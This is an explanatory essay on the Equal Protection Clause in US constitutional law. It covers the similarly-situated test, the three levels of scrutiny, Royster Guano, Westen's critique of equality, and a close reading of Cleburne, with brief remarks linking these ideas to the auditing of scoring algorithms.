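# Equal protection in United States constitutional law: similar treatment, disparate impact and fairness metrics

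## The Equal Protection Clause and the questions a court asks

The Equal Protection Clause is part of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868. It forbids any state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws." Courts apply it when a government classifies people, for example by race in drawing voting districts, by sex in school athletics, or by age or income in ordinary regulation.

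The meaning of "equal protection" was unclear from the start. Every draft of the amendment's first section guaranteed it, according to *Fourteenth Amendment: Equal Protection and Other Rights* (2022), a chapter of the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution. The sponsors wanted a firm basis for civil rights legislation that Congress had already passed, so that no later majority could simply repeal it. But they disagreed about what the words meant, and the surviving debates do not settle it. The Supreme Court recognized early on that African Americans were the main intended beneficiaries. The text covers "any person", though, and judges eventually applied it to every distinction a legislature or agency makes. As late as 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes could still dismiss the clause as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments."

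Judges read the Equal Protection Clause as "essentially a direction that all persons similarly situated should be treated alike," as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985). People are similarly situated when they are alike in the respects that matter to the purpose of the law or decision. Older cases, such as *Royster Guano* (1920), use "similarly circumstanced" for the same idea. A more literal reading would make government impossible, because nearly every law treats some people differently from others, including laws that set driving ages, tax brackets and licensing exams. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court quoted one of its older opinions to acknowledge that equal protection "must coexist with the practical necessity that most legislation classifies."

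### Whom the clause binds

The clause applies only to states, including their cities, school boards and police departments, and not to the federal government. This mattered in 1954. On the day the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states may not segregate public schools by race, it also had to decide a case from the District of Columbia, which is not a state. The Fifth Amendment applies there, but it guarantees "due process of law" and has no equal protection clause.

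In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court applied equal protection to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, reasoning that the two guarantees overlap, though they are not always interchangeable. The Court said that some discrimination is so unjustifiable that it deprives a person of liberty without due process. It held that segregated schooling did so because it had no reasonable relation to any proper governmental objective. Chief Justice Earl Warren added that it would be "unthinkable" for the same Constitution to impose a lesser duty on the federal government than on the states. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court referred to the Fifth Amendment's "equal protection component" without further argument.

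The Equal Protection Clause does not normally bind private companies. The Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that the Fourteenth Amendment "erects no shield against merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful," a rule lawyers call the state action doctrine. An applicant whom a private bank or employer turns away because of race therefore normally has a claim under a statute rather than under the Clause. Congress has relied mainly on its power to regulate commerce to pass antidiscrimination laws that bind private parties, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employers and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lenders.

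It is sometimes hard to say whether the state has acted, as when a minor official discriminates in a way that state law forbids, or when a private firm has an unusually close relationship with a public authority. The Constitution Annotated says that the Court defined state action narrowly after the Civil War and broadly in the race cases of the 1950s and 1960s. A benefits office that denies a claim because of a score from purchased software looks like a much easier case, since the denial is the office's own act, whoever wrote the software.

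### Five terms

A classification is a line that a law or official decision draws between people it treats differently. In the early 1970s, applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a written test of verbal ability called Test 21. The pass mark was a classification because it separated applicants by score.

It was also a facially neutral rule, meaning one whose terms do not mention race, sex or another protected trait. Neutral rules still classify people, but in court, the trait a rule uses matters more than whether it classifies at all.

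Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait. In *Bolling*, for example, officials refused to admit black children to a school for white children solely because of their race.

A facially neutral rule has a disparate impact, which the Court also calls a "disproportionate impact", when it burdens one group more heavily than another. Test 21 had a disparate impact because black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants.

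Discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. If the city had picked Test 21 because it expected fewer black applicants to pass, the constitutional case would be very different, even though the test, the pass mark and the failure rates would be the same.

Statutes such as Title VII create disparate-impact liability, which is liability for an unjustified disparate impact without proof of discriminatory purpose. The impact itself is a fact about outcomes, and whether anyone is liable for it depends on which law applies.

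### Three levels of review

A government may treat similar people differently if it has a good enough reason, and how good the reason must be depends mostly on the trait used to distinguish them. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026), a briefing for Congress on the case of that name, lists what a court examines: whom the law treats differently, the government's rationale, and the fit between the two, meaning how closely the distinction matches the rationale. The Supreme Court has sorted cases into three levels of scrutiny.

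| Level of review | Trigger | Required interest | Required fit | Who usually wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Any trait not listed below, such as age, income or disability | Legitimate | Rational relation | The government |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex | Important | Substantial relation | Either side |
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin, alienage (not being a citizen); also burdens on fundamental rights | Compelling | Narrow tailoring | The challenger |

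The last column is a rule of thumb, not a count of cases. The table also leaves out a few refinements, such as the somewhat heightened review of laws that disadvantage children born outside marriage.

The levels reflect how far judges trust the ordinary political process. In *Cleburne*, the Supreme Court explained that courts presume legislation is valid because the Constitution presumes that voters and their representatives will eventually correct even foolish decisions. But race, alienage and national origin are so seldom relevant to any legitimate goal that judges take a law based on them to reflect prejudice, and the people it burdens are unlikely to get it repealed soon. Sex falls in between. It is generally not a sensible reason to treat people differently, and laws based on it have often reflected outdated ideas about what men and women can do. However, the Court has never ruled it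 out as a basis for legislation, partly because some physical differences are real.

Under rational-basis review, a court upholds a law if anyone can reasonably conceive of facts that would justify it. The law may cover too many people or too few, since a classification need not have what the Court calls "mathematical nicety". Governments still lose occasionally, and *Cleburne* is the best-known example.

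Intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict. Virginia lost in 1996 when it defended a men-only military college, but West Virginia and Idaho won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), a challenge to their laws keeping transgender girls off girls' school teams. These laws classify by sex, so the states had to show an important interest, and the Court accepted safety and competitive fairness. The dispute was over whether the laws fit those interests closely enough. The plaintiffs conceded that the interests justify excluding most of the athletes the laws exclude, but argued that they do not justify excluding transgender girls who have taken puberty blockers or hormones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a law must be substantially related to the overall problem, not to every individual's case, so a state does not have to compare athletes one by one.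 A mismatch affecting an "especially large subclass" might still show that the fit is too loose.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, wanted the trial court to find the facts about the athletes' physical abilities before any court ruled. She pointed to earlier sex-discrimination cases where the Court had considered subclasses, such as unmarried fathers who had a relationship with their children. The justices therefore disagreed about how inaccurate a sex-based line may be for the people it fits worst. The majority called the plaintiffs' position a "backdoor argument for strict scrutiny", a test that requires a much closer fit between the line and the reason for it.

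Courts applying strict scrutiny accept few government interests as compelling. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court began with two that its precedents had recognized: preventing imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons, and remedying specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. It added a third, compliance with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, but read that section narrowly. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-black congressional district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated the Act. The Court ruled against the state, holding that the Act had not required the new district and that the state therefore had no compelling interest in using race.

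Courts apply strict scrutiny to all racial classifications, including those meant to help a disadvantaged group. The justices argued for years about whether that purpose justified gentler review, and in *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995) the Court decided that it did not.

### The order of the questions

With the terms and levels in hand, an equal protection case runs roughly like this:

1. Is there government action?
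2. Does the rule classify, and by what trait?
3. Who is similarly situated, given the purpose of the rule?
4. Does the government's reason suffice at the level of review that the trait calls for?
5. If the rule is neutral as to protected traits, what is its impact, and did the people who adopted it have a discriminatory purpose?

Judges do not always separate the question of who is similarly situated from the question of whether the reason suffices, because both depend on the law's purpose. In *B. P. J.*, for example, the Supreme Court approved the sports laws partly on the ground that the sexes "are not similarly situated in certain circumstances", and it said so while discussing fit.

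The trait a law uses to classify people can decide nearly the whole case, as it did in the Supreme Court's *Skrmetti* decision. A 2023 Tennessee law barred healthcare providers from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress from a mismatch between gender identity and biological sex. The law allowed the same drugs for other conditions, such as precocious puberty. No one disputed that this was government action. The challengers argued that the law classified by sex because a teenager whose biological sex is male could take testosterone to live as a boy, while one whose biological sex is female could not. A sex classification would have brought intermediate scrutiny.

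Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a medical treatment is a drug together with the condition it treats. Under that definition, the law classified patients by age and diagnosis, and both classifications applied to boys and girls alike. He then tested whether changing the patient's sex would change the result. Under the law, a transgender boy cannot get testosterone for gender dysphoria. If his biological sex were male, he still could not get it, because he would still have no permitted diagnosis.

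Sotomayor's dissent in that case rested on an analogy to a hypothetical law that bars minors from religious services "inconsistent with" their religion. A Jewish child could go to a synagogue but not to a church, and a Christian child could do the reverse. She argued that such a law plainly classifies by religion, so a law that depends on inconsistency with a patient's sex must classify by sex. The majority acknowledged that the religious law might well trigger heightened scrutiny but denied that a limit on a drug's medical uses was comparable.

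The answer depends largely on what one holds fixed while changing the patient's sex. The challengers held fixed the aim of living as a boy, so changing the patient's sex changes whether the treatment is allowed. The majority held fixed the lack of a permitted diagnosis, so the treatment is barred for either sex. The text of the clause does not require either choice. The majority did recognize that legislators cannot always avoid a classification through careful wording. A ban on marrying "an individual of a different race" would be a racial classification even though it names no race, because each partner's race would still determine who could marry whom.

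The Court found that the law did not classify by sex or by transgender status, so it treated the law as neutral. A neutral law gets heightened review only if it has an invidious discriminatory purpose, and the challengers had not argued that this one did. The Court therefore applied rational-basis review, and Tennessee's concerns about medical risk and later regret were enough to satisfy it.

In a case about a neutral rule, unequal results may help to show that officials had a discriminatory purpose, and proof of that purpose brings heightened review. The Supreme Court said in *Davis* that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant", but it is "not the sole touchstone" of unconstitutional discrimination.

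The Supreme Court never replaced a test of similar treatment with a test of equal results. Several lower federal courts tried an impact test in the early 1970s, in cases about public employment, zoning and housing, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1976.

People who build or audit algorithms face the same questions, because a model that scores applicants also distinguishes between them. Someone has to decide which applicants count as alike, and how to interpret a gap between groups when group membership was not an input. If a government agency uses the model, a court can ask it those questions under the Constitution.

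## Deciding who is similarly situated: Royster Guano

Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge who must treat "similarly situated" people alike has to choose which similarities matter. Later courts borrowed their formula for this choice from *F. S. Royster Guano Company v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (1920), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a fertilizer company's taxes.

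### The tax and the exemption

Royster was a Virginia corporation with one plant in Norfolk County and several in other states. In 1916 it earned about $260,000 in Virginia and about $270,000 elsewhere. Virginia taxed income at 1 percent, wherever a company earned it. But a second law, approved the same day, exempted Virginia corporations that did no business in the state beyond holding their stockholders' meetings there.

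Leaving deductions aside, Royster owed $2,600 on its Virginia profits and $2,700 on the $270,000 it earned in other states. It was willing to pay the $2,600 but sued over the $2,700. An imaginary company, also chartered in Virginia, that earned the same $270,000 in other states and nothing at home would have owed nothing. The exemption was also all-or-nothing. If the imaginary company had opened a small depot in Norfolk and made $100 there, it would have owed $2,701.

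Virginia's courts upheld the tax, and the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote that states have wide discretion to classify, especially in taxation. But a classification "must be reasonable, not arbitrary", and must rest on a difference that has a "fair and substantial relation" to the law's object, so that the state treats everyone "similarly circumstanced" alike.

A judge who applies this formula has to identify the law's purpose and the fact that separates the two groups, then ask whether that fact has much to do with the purpose. If it doesn't, the two groups are "similarly circumstanced", even if they differ in other ways. Royster's plant in Norfolk was a real difference between it and the exempt companies, but Pitney reasoned that this difference had too little to do with the law's purpose.

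Pitney thought the exemption had two reasons behind it: Virginia gave no protection to business done elsewhere, and the states where that business took place presumably taxed it already. Both reasons applied equally to Royster's outside plants. If anything, Royster had the stronger claim to an exemption, because its local business benefited the state and it also paid tax on its Virginia profits. Pitney suspected that the legislature had not noticed the mismatch, because in 1918, shortly after Royster sued, it stopped taxing the outside income of companies in Royster's position. But an oversight was no defense, because the Court was judging the distinction the law itself made between the two companies.

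### Brandeis's other purpose

Pitney said that the majority could not conceive of any ground for the exemption that left Royster out. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting with Holmes, offered one. States competed for the fees that companies paid for corporate charters, and a company that did all its business elsewhere could easily give up its Virginia charter and incorporate in a cheaper state. Virginia therefore had reason to exempt it. A company with a plant in Virginia had other advantages to keep it there.

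Brandeis cited figures to show that the worry was realistic. In 1915–16, Virginia collected $114,175.80 in organization, registration and franchise charges and issued 1,067 charters, many of them to companies that apparently planned to operate wholly outside the state. He considered it enough that legislators "may have believed" this, without claiming to know that they had thought about it.

The two justices agreed about the facts and, more or less, about the need for a reasonable ground of difference, but they disagreed about the exemption's purpose. If it was meant to spare income that Virginia did not protect, Royster and the imaginary company were alike. If it was meant to keep companies that could easily move from leaving, the two differed in the relevant respect.

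A judge can also settle the case by stating the law's purpose very narrowly or very broadly. Pitney first described the exemption's purpose as exempting corporations that did no business in Virginia. Any law fits its purpose perfectly when the purpose only repeats the classification, which is presumably why he went on to look for the reasons behind the exemption. If the purpose is stated broadly, as just raising revenue, it is hard to see why Virginia should exempt anyone. The useful purposes lie between these extremes, and legislators often do not say which one they had in mind.

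Brandeis's approach is much closer to modern rational-basis review, so Royster would probably lose today. The majority's formula outlived the result.

### Counting the errors in a classification

In *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, a 1949 law review article, Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek gave lawyers a more exact way to describe how well a law's classification fits its purpose. They compared the people who have the trait that the law uses with the people who present the problem that the law is meant to address. In a perfect classification, the two groups are the same. A law is over-inclusive if it catches people who do not present the problem, and their example was Herod's order to kill a whole group of infants to reach one child. A law is under-inclusive if it misses people who do present the problem, and many laws have both faults.

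Suppose a city employs 1,000 bus drivers and bars anyone over 70 from driving, because it wants to remove drivers whose reflexes are too slow. Suppose also that a test could identify every such driver.

| | Reflexes too slow | Reflexes good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, barred | 30 | 70 |
| 70 or under, allowed to drive | 50 | 850 |

The rule bars 100 of the 1,000 drivers. It is over-inclusive because 70 of the drivers it bars are not slow, and under-inclusive because it leaves 50 slow drivers on the road. It classifies the other 880 drivers correctly.

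Now suppose the city defends the same rule as a way to open up jobs for younger drivers. All 100 of the barred drivers hold jobs that the city wants to free, so the rule wrongly bars nobody, though the drivers' ages and reflexes haven't changed. The fit in *Royster* also depends on the purpose. Under Pitney's purpose, the exemption was under-inclusive because it did not cover Royster's $270,000 of outside income. Under Brandeis's purpose, it may have fitted quite well.

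Errors can therefore be counted only after someone has decided what the rule's purpose is. The count also doesn't determine how many errors are too many, which depends on the level of review. A court would very likely uphold the bus rule under rational-basis review even though it misclassifies 70 people.

### Westen's objection

If everything depends on the law's purpose, the principle of equality may contribute nothing, as the law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). His article set off a long dispute and is the most direct challenge to the idea that judges can decide cases by asking who is similarly situated.

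Westen started from the maxim that likes should be treated alike. "Likes" must mean people who are alike in the respects that matter. If it meant people alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, and if it meant people alike in some respect, everyone would have to get the same treatment. Only some further standard can establish which respects matter, but such a standard already tells us how to treat each person. If the rule is that every citizen may vote, then Ann may vote because she is a citizen, and so may Bob. Adding that they should be treated alike tells us nothing new. Westen concluded that the language of equality is superfluous, and also harmful, because it hides the standard that determines how people should be treated.

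The argument also applies easily to constitutional law. In *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, Cohen accepted that at least some decisions under the clause make sense only with constitutional values from outside the idea of equality. The title alludes to Gertrude Stein's remark about Oakland that there is no there there.

One reply was that Westen's argument would dispose of rules as well. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982), asked why the First Amendment protects a protester who hangs the governor in effigy but not one who hangs the governor. Both acts express a political opinion, and neither consists of spoken words. Burton thought that we answer by judging the effigy to be more like a speech attacking the governor, and the hanging more like an ordinary murder. The words "freedom of speech" do not specify that comparison. Rules therefore depend on judgments of likeness and on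 values outside the rules, just as equality does. This is a good answer to Westen's proposal to drop equality and keep rules, but it does not give equality any content, and Burton admitted that identifying the grounds for calling two cases alike remains "no small problem".

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, conceded that equality alone is obviously insufficient, but held that it is still necessary because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that emptiness is part of what the word "equality" means.

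*Royster* gives Chemerinsky's side some support. The company complained that Virginia taxed its outside income while exempting the same kind of income earned by other companies. It did not claim a freestanding right to keep that income untaxed. On the Court's reasoning, the legislature could apparently have cured the problem by taxing both companies or by taxing neither. A rule only about how to treat Royster would not allow both cures. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) explains Westen's point with a different kind of case, in which police break up black citizens' demonstrations and leave white citizens' alone. Banning everyone's demonstrations would end the inequality but would not satisfy people who have a right to demonstrate, so the comparison is secondary in that case.

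Waldron reviewed Westen's later book, *Speaking of Equality*, and agreed with much of it. If a police force sets a minimum height that fewer women than men can meet, arguing about the meaning of "equal treatment" doesn't settle the dispute. The force applies one rule to everybody, and the real disagreement is over whether height is a proper test for police officers. Waldron added that calling two things equal requires a degree of precision as well as a standard. Objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces differ on a laboratory balance, but both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale. The choice of scale depends on the purpose of the weighing, and people who design similarity measures for machine learning must make the same kind of choice.

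Waldron illustrated the problem of choosing between standards with the distribution of gas masks in Israel during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when there were not enough for everyone living under Israeli control. A government could give priority to citizens, to rescue workers, or to the people most at risk. It could apply any of these rules consistently, so the maxim of treating likes alike can't be used to choose among them. Waldron's deeper test was whether the government can justify the rule in terms of the interests of everyone it governs, including those who go without. Rescue workers may save people who have no mask. Giving masks to people with a 50 percent chance of harm might bring their risk near the 10 percent that people with sealed rooms already face. Noncitizens gain nothing from a citizens-first rule. Equal concern for everyone therefore counts against that rule, but doesn't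 decide between the other two.

Westen could answer, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a right to "equal concern" is just a right to concern that everybody has, and "equal" adds nothing. Waldron allowed that this might be true but saw no reason to give up the word "equal", since people use it to reject claims that some human beings are worth more than others.

Waldron's reply seems the best, but it does not refute Westen's narrower claim, because equal concern is a moral standard that someone has to add to the maxim. In 1997, Peters also accepted that the usual formula is a tautology. He identified a version that is not a tautology, which holds that one person's having received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give it to another person in the same position. Peters (2000) was still arguing against that version when Kenneth Simons defended the use of equality in legal and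 moral decisions.

A judge cannot decide a case by asking whether people are "similarly situated" until the judge has settled on the law's purpose and on which differences the Constitution allows a state to use in pursuing it.

### Two later uses of the formula

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Reed* (1971) shows why the formula is not enough. Sally and Cecil Reed had separated before their adopted son Richard died without a will, leaving property worth less than $1,000. Each asked an Idaho court to let them administer the estate. Idaho law ranked possible administrators in eleven classes, with "the father or mother" in a single class. It broke ties within a class with the rule that "males must be preferred to females". The judge appointed Cecil, apparently without comparing the parents' abilities.

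Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted the *Royster* formula and tested the preference against two purposes. One was to rank people by their relationship to the person who had died. A father and mother are similarly situated for that purpose, as Idaho recognized by putting them in the same class, so preferring the father violated the clause.

The other purpose, which the Idaho Supreme Court had relied on, was to spare probate courts a hearing over which parent would do the job better. Burger agreed that this had some legitimacy but called it arbitrary to prefer one sex merely to avoid hearings. The preference did avoid hearings, but almost any tie-breaker would do so equally well, including a preference for the taller parent or for the mother. How well the preference served its purpose therefore cannot explain why Idaho lost. The explanation is a judgment that sex is a bad reason for choosing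 between two parents, although the Court did not openly adopt a stricter test for sex classifications until 1976.

*Plyler v. Doe* (1982) raised the same problem of purposes that any line would serve. Texas withheld state school funds for children who were not lawfully in the country and let districts refuse to enroll them. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion acknowledged that the Constitution does not require states to treat different things as the same, and that legislatures make the initial decision about what is different. The children's immigration status was a real difference, but Brennan reasoned that they had not chosen it and that denying them a basic education would stigmatize them for life. He therefore required Texas to show that its law furthered a substantial goal.

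Texas said it wanted to save money and protect the quality of its schools. As Brennan observed, excluding any group of children saves money, so that goal could not explain why Texas had chosen this group. These children were much like lawfully present immigrant children in what they needed from a school and what it cost to teach them, and the majority compared the two groups as pupils. Burger, who had written *Reed*, dissented with three colleagues. He thought the law unwise but did not think it irrational for a state to decide that it owed less to people who had no right to be there. He considered legal status relevant to deciding whom the state should support.

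### Claims by one person

The tax law defined the class of companies Royster belonged to, and the probate law defined Sally Reed's class. But sometimes an official singles out one person for no reason connected with any group.

Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded an easement, or right to use, over a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She said that officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her claim proceed. It held that a person can sue as a "class of one" by alleging that officials intentionally treated her differently from others similarly situated and had no rational basis for doing so. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that every zoning mistake might become a constitutional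 case, and he relied on the allegation of ill will to limit such claims.

Olech was fairly easy to compare with others, because other owners had wanted the same water connection and the village usually made the same demand of them. In his majority opinion in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), Chief Justice Roberts said that public employment is different. Anup Engquist, who lost her job with the state, claimed that her superiors had acted out of malice. Roberts answered that decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal depend on many subjective judgments about individuals, so treating employees differently is an accepted part of managing them. He compared this to a police officer ticketing one speeding driver among many. That driver cannot complain merely because the others were not ticketed, although she could if the officer had chosen her because of her race or sex.

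The Court therefore barred class-of-one claims by public employees, who can still sue over discrimination based on race, sex or other group membership. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had confused discretion with arbitrariness. He argued that an employer with discretion may choose among many reasons, but that Engquist claimed Oregon had no rational reason.

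## Testing the reason for different treatment: Cleburne

In July 1980, Jan Hannah bought a four-bedroom house in Cleburne, Texas. She intended to lease it to Cleburne Living Center, a company she partly owned, as a group home for 13 men and women with intellectual disabilities, with staff supervising them at all times. The zoning ordinance let owners open apartment houses, boarding houses, fraternity houses, hospitals and nursing homes in that part of the city without special permission, but hospitals for the "feeble-minded" needed a special permit, valid for only a year. The city classified the home as such a hospital, and after a public hearing the council voted 3 to 1 to refuse the permit.

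The company sued. The trial court found that the city would have allowed an otherwise identical home if its residents had not been disabled. Disability had therefore made the difference, and the remaining question was whether the city had a good enough reason to rely on it. The trial court ruled that it did, but an appeals court, applying intermediate scrutiny, ruled that it didn't. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the city had violated the Equal Protection Clause, but they disagreed about the level of review and how much of the ordinance to strike down.

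### Why disability gets only rational-basis review

Justice Byron White, writing for six justices, first rejected the appeals court's use of intermediate scrutiny, mainly because intellectual disability is often relevant to what governments do. People who have it are less able to cope with everyday life, some slightly and some severely, so schools and social services have to take it into account. White thought legislators advised by professionals would do this better than judges.

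He also observed that legislatures were already helping disabled people. Congress had banned discrimination against them in federally funded programs, and a Texas statute recognized their right to live in a group home. Such laws treat disabled people differently for their own benefit, and White worried that legislators might pass fewer of them if they had to justify each one to a skeptical court. He took the same laws as evidence that disabled people could get lawmakers' attention and so were not politically powerless. Finally, he saw no principled way to give closer review to this group and refuse it to the elderly, the mentally ill and the infirm.

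Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for himself and two colleagues, answered that a trait can be relevant in some settings but not others. His example was a "men only" sign, which is ordinary on a bathroom but alarming on a courthouse. Sex is sometimes relevant to legislation too, yet courts apply intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications to separate the justified ones from the rest. Marshall also thought that White drew the wrong conclusion from recent legislation. In 1973, four justices, including White, had cited new laws against sex discrimination as a reason to review sex classifications more closely. Racial classifications also had not become less suspect after Congress passed civil rights laws.

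Marshall put more weight on history. Between 1907 and 1931, 29 states passed compulsory sterilization laws as part of a campaign to stop "feeble-minded" people from having children. Cleburne's 1965 ordinance repeated an exclusion from its 1947 ordinance, which had copied word for word one that Dallas adopted in 1929.

Marshall's reply on relevance is hard to rebut, because White's argument, taken at face value, would also rule out intermediate scrutiny for sex. White's worry about where to stop is harder to dismiss than his argument about relevance. Marshall acknowledged that no single feature identifies the groups that need protection. Children cannot vote, for example, but hardly anyone thinks courts should view laws about children with suspicion.

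### Comparing the home with what the city allowed

White applied the test that governments nearly always pass and held that Cleburne failed it. He accepted that the home's residents differed from people in boarding houses or hospitals. But he considered this difference largely irrelevant unless the home threatened a legitimate interest of the city in a way that the permitted uses did not.

The council had objected that the house stood on a "five hundred year flood plain", land with roughly a 1-in-500 chance of flooding in any year. Flooding is a real danger, especially to people who need help leaving a building, but it could not explain why only the group home needed a permit. The city would have allowed a hospital or a nursing home on the same lot without one, and many of their patients would also need help leaving.

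The objection to crowding failed in the same way. The council thought 13 people were too many for the house, but the city would not have limited the number of residents if it had been a dormitory or a boarding house. The home also met the federal standard for floor space per resident. As the appeals court had remarked, the city never explained why other people could live in these "crowded" conditions when people with intellectual disabilities could not.

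The council also worried about legal responsibility for what the residents might do. It had no such worry about fraternity houses, and White found it hard to believe that people with mild or moderate disabilities would be a special hazard. In the lower courts, the city had cited traffic, fire and neighborhood peace, but these concerns apply equally to apartment buildings and fraternities.

The council feared that students at the junior high school across the street would harass the residents. White replied that about 30 students with intellectual disabilities already attended the school, so the city evidently did not think that such people had to be kept away from it. He added that denying a permit because of a vague fear of how others might behave would let part of the community justify what would otherwise be an equal protection violation.

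Comparing the home with the permitted uses does not answer the neighbors' objections, because the neighbors presumably would not have felt the same way about a nursing home. Most of the property owners within 200 feet of the house had a negative attitude toward the home, and elderly residents were afraid of it. White therefore rejected their objections on another ground. He held that dislike and fear, unsupported by anything a zoning board may properly consider, are not legitimate reasons for treating the home differently. The city's voters could not order a violation of the Constitution by referendum, so the council could not commit one by deferring to some of them.

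White concluded that the permit requirement appeared to rest on "an irrational prejudice" against people with intellectual disabilities.

His method can be used on almost any decision that treats one group worse than another. It is to find people whom the rule treats better and ask whether the stated reason applies equally to them. If it does, it cannot explain the difference in treatment. Otherwise, one still has to ask whether a government may act on that reason. Suppose a city housing office rejects applicants with a past eviction because they may miss rent payments. If it accepts applicants with large debts, who miss payments just as often, then the risk of missed rent does not explain the rejections. The majority in *Royster Guano* had reasoned similarly when it observed that both reasons for Virginia's tax exemption applied to Royster's outside plants.

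A failed comparison does not prove prejudice, though. The housing office may have overlooked the applicants with debts, or it may plan to deal with them next year. Marshall attacked White's opinion mainly over how much a court should infer from a failed comparison.

### A stricter test than the Court admitted

Marshall agreed that the city should lose but denied that it could lose under ordinary rational-basis review. That test lets a legislature deal with a problem one step at a time. The Court had let Oklahoma regulate opticians more strictly than optometrists and New Orleans keep new businesses out of an area where it tolerated old ones. By the same logic, Cleburne could have started with group homes and left fraternity houses for later. Judges applying the usual test also do not search the record for evidence behind a law or make the government prove that its distinctions are sensible.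 White, however, had found the record inadequate and the city's worries "difficult to believe".

Marshall called this "second order" rational-basis review and thought the Court should have admitted to using it. Otherwise, he worried, lower courts would not know when to look this closely, and some might start to look just as closely at ordinary business regulation. He regarded close review of business regulation as a small step back toward *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

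Marshall also objected to the remedy. The majority held the ordinance invalid only as applied to this home, so it remained in force for later applicants. Expert testimony showed that about 89 percent of people with intellectual disabilities had mild ones. Marshall therefore considered the ordinance wrong about roughly nine-tenths of the people it covered, and he would have struck down the whole permit requirement for homes like this one.

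Justice John Paul Stevens joined White's opinion but also wrote separately, and Chief Justice Burger agreed with him. Stevens did not believe that the Court had three separate tests. In every case, he asked whether an impartial lawmaker could logically believe that a classification served a public purpose important enough to outweigh the harm to the people it disadvantaged. He also considered how those people would see it. A person with an intellectual disability might accept special limits on driving or operating dangerous machinery, but Stevens could not believe that any rational member of the group would approve of what Cleburne had done.

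On this view, White was not secretly applying a stricter test, because "rational" had always included impartiality. The view also explains why the neighbors' hostility could not justify the different treatment, since an impartial lawmaker would not act on it. The drawback is that judges must weigh a law's benefits against its harms, which the usual form of rational-basis review does not require.

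### Is there a "rational basis with bite"?

Commentators have called the approach in *Cleburne* "rational basis with bite". Winkler notes in *Cleburne (City of) v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc. 473 U.S. 432 (1985)* that the case is one of a handful in which the Court has struck down a law under this normally deferential standard.

White relied on *U.S. Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973). Congress had denied food stamps to any household that included someone unrelated to the rest. The government said the rule prevented fraud, but the program already had separate rules against fraud, and people with enough money could rearrange their households to avoid the new one. The legislative record suggested that Congress wanted to exclude "hippies". The Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate interest.

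The Court reasoned similarly in *Romer v. Evans* (1996). Colorado's voters had amended the state constitution to forbid state and local governments from protecting gay, lesbian and bisexual people against discrimination. Colorado said the amendment respected the freedom of landlords and employers who had moral objections, and saved money for other civil rights work. The Court thought the amendment was so much broader than these reasons required that only hostility to the group seemed to explain it.

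Three other cases point the other way. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a federal law on small satellite television systems. A system that linked separately owned buildings needed a local franchise, or operating license, but one that linked commonly owned buildings did not if it used no public right-of-way. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the exempt systems might typically be smaller, so regulating them might not be worth the cost. Nobody had to show that this was true or that Congress had considered it. A challenger must rule out every conceivable reason for the law, while the legislature may rely on rational speculation without evidence.

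*Heller v. Doe* (1993) is harder to square with reading *Cleburne* as a special rule for disability, because it concerned the same group of people. Kentucky could commit people with intellectual disabilities to an institution on "clear and convincing" evidence, but it needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt to commit people with mental illness. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, reasoned that intellectual disability appears early in life and is easier to diagnose, so a lower standard of proof need not produce more mistakes. Justice David Souter, dissenting, did not think easier proof justified giving a person's liberty less protection. Kennedy also wrote that the Court had not purported to apply a different standard of review in *Cleburne*.

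In *Board of Trustees of the University of Alabama v. Garrett* (2001), state employees sought damages under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Congress's power to allow such suits against states depended partly on how much disability discrimination the Constitution itself forbids. Citing *Cleburne*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that a state need not make special accommodations for disabled people as long as it acts rationally. Evidence of prejudice was not enough to show a constitutional violation if a rational reason was also available. This reasoning is in tension with White's opinion in *Cleburne*, which refused closer review partly because legislatures were protecting disabled people. The *Garrett* majority treated the low level of review as a reason to limit what Congress could do for them.

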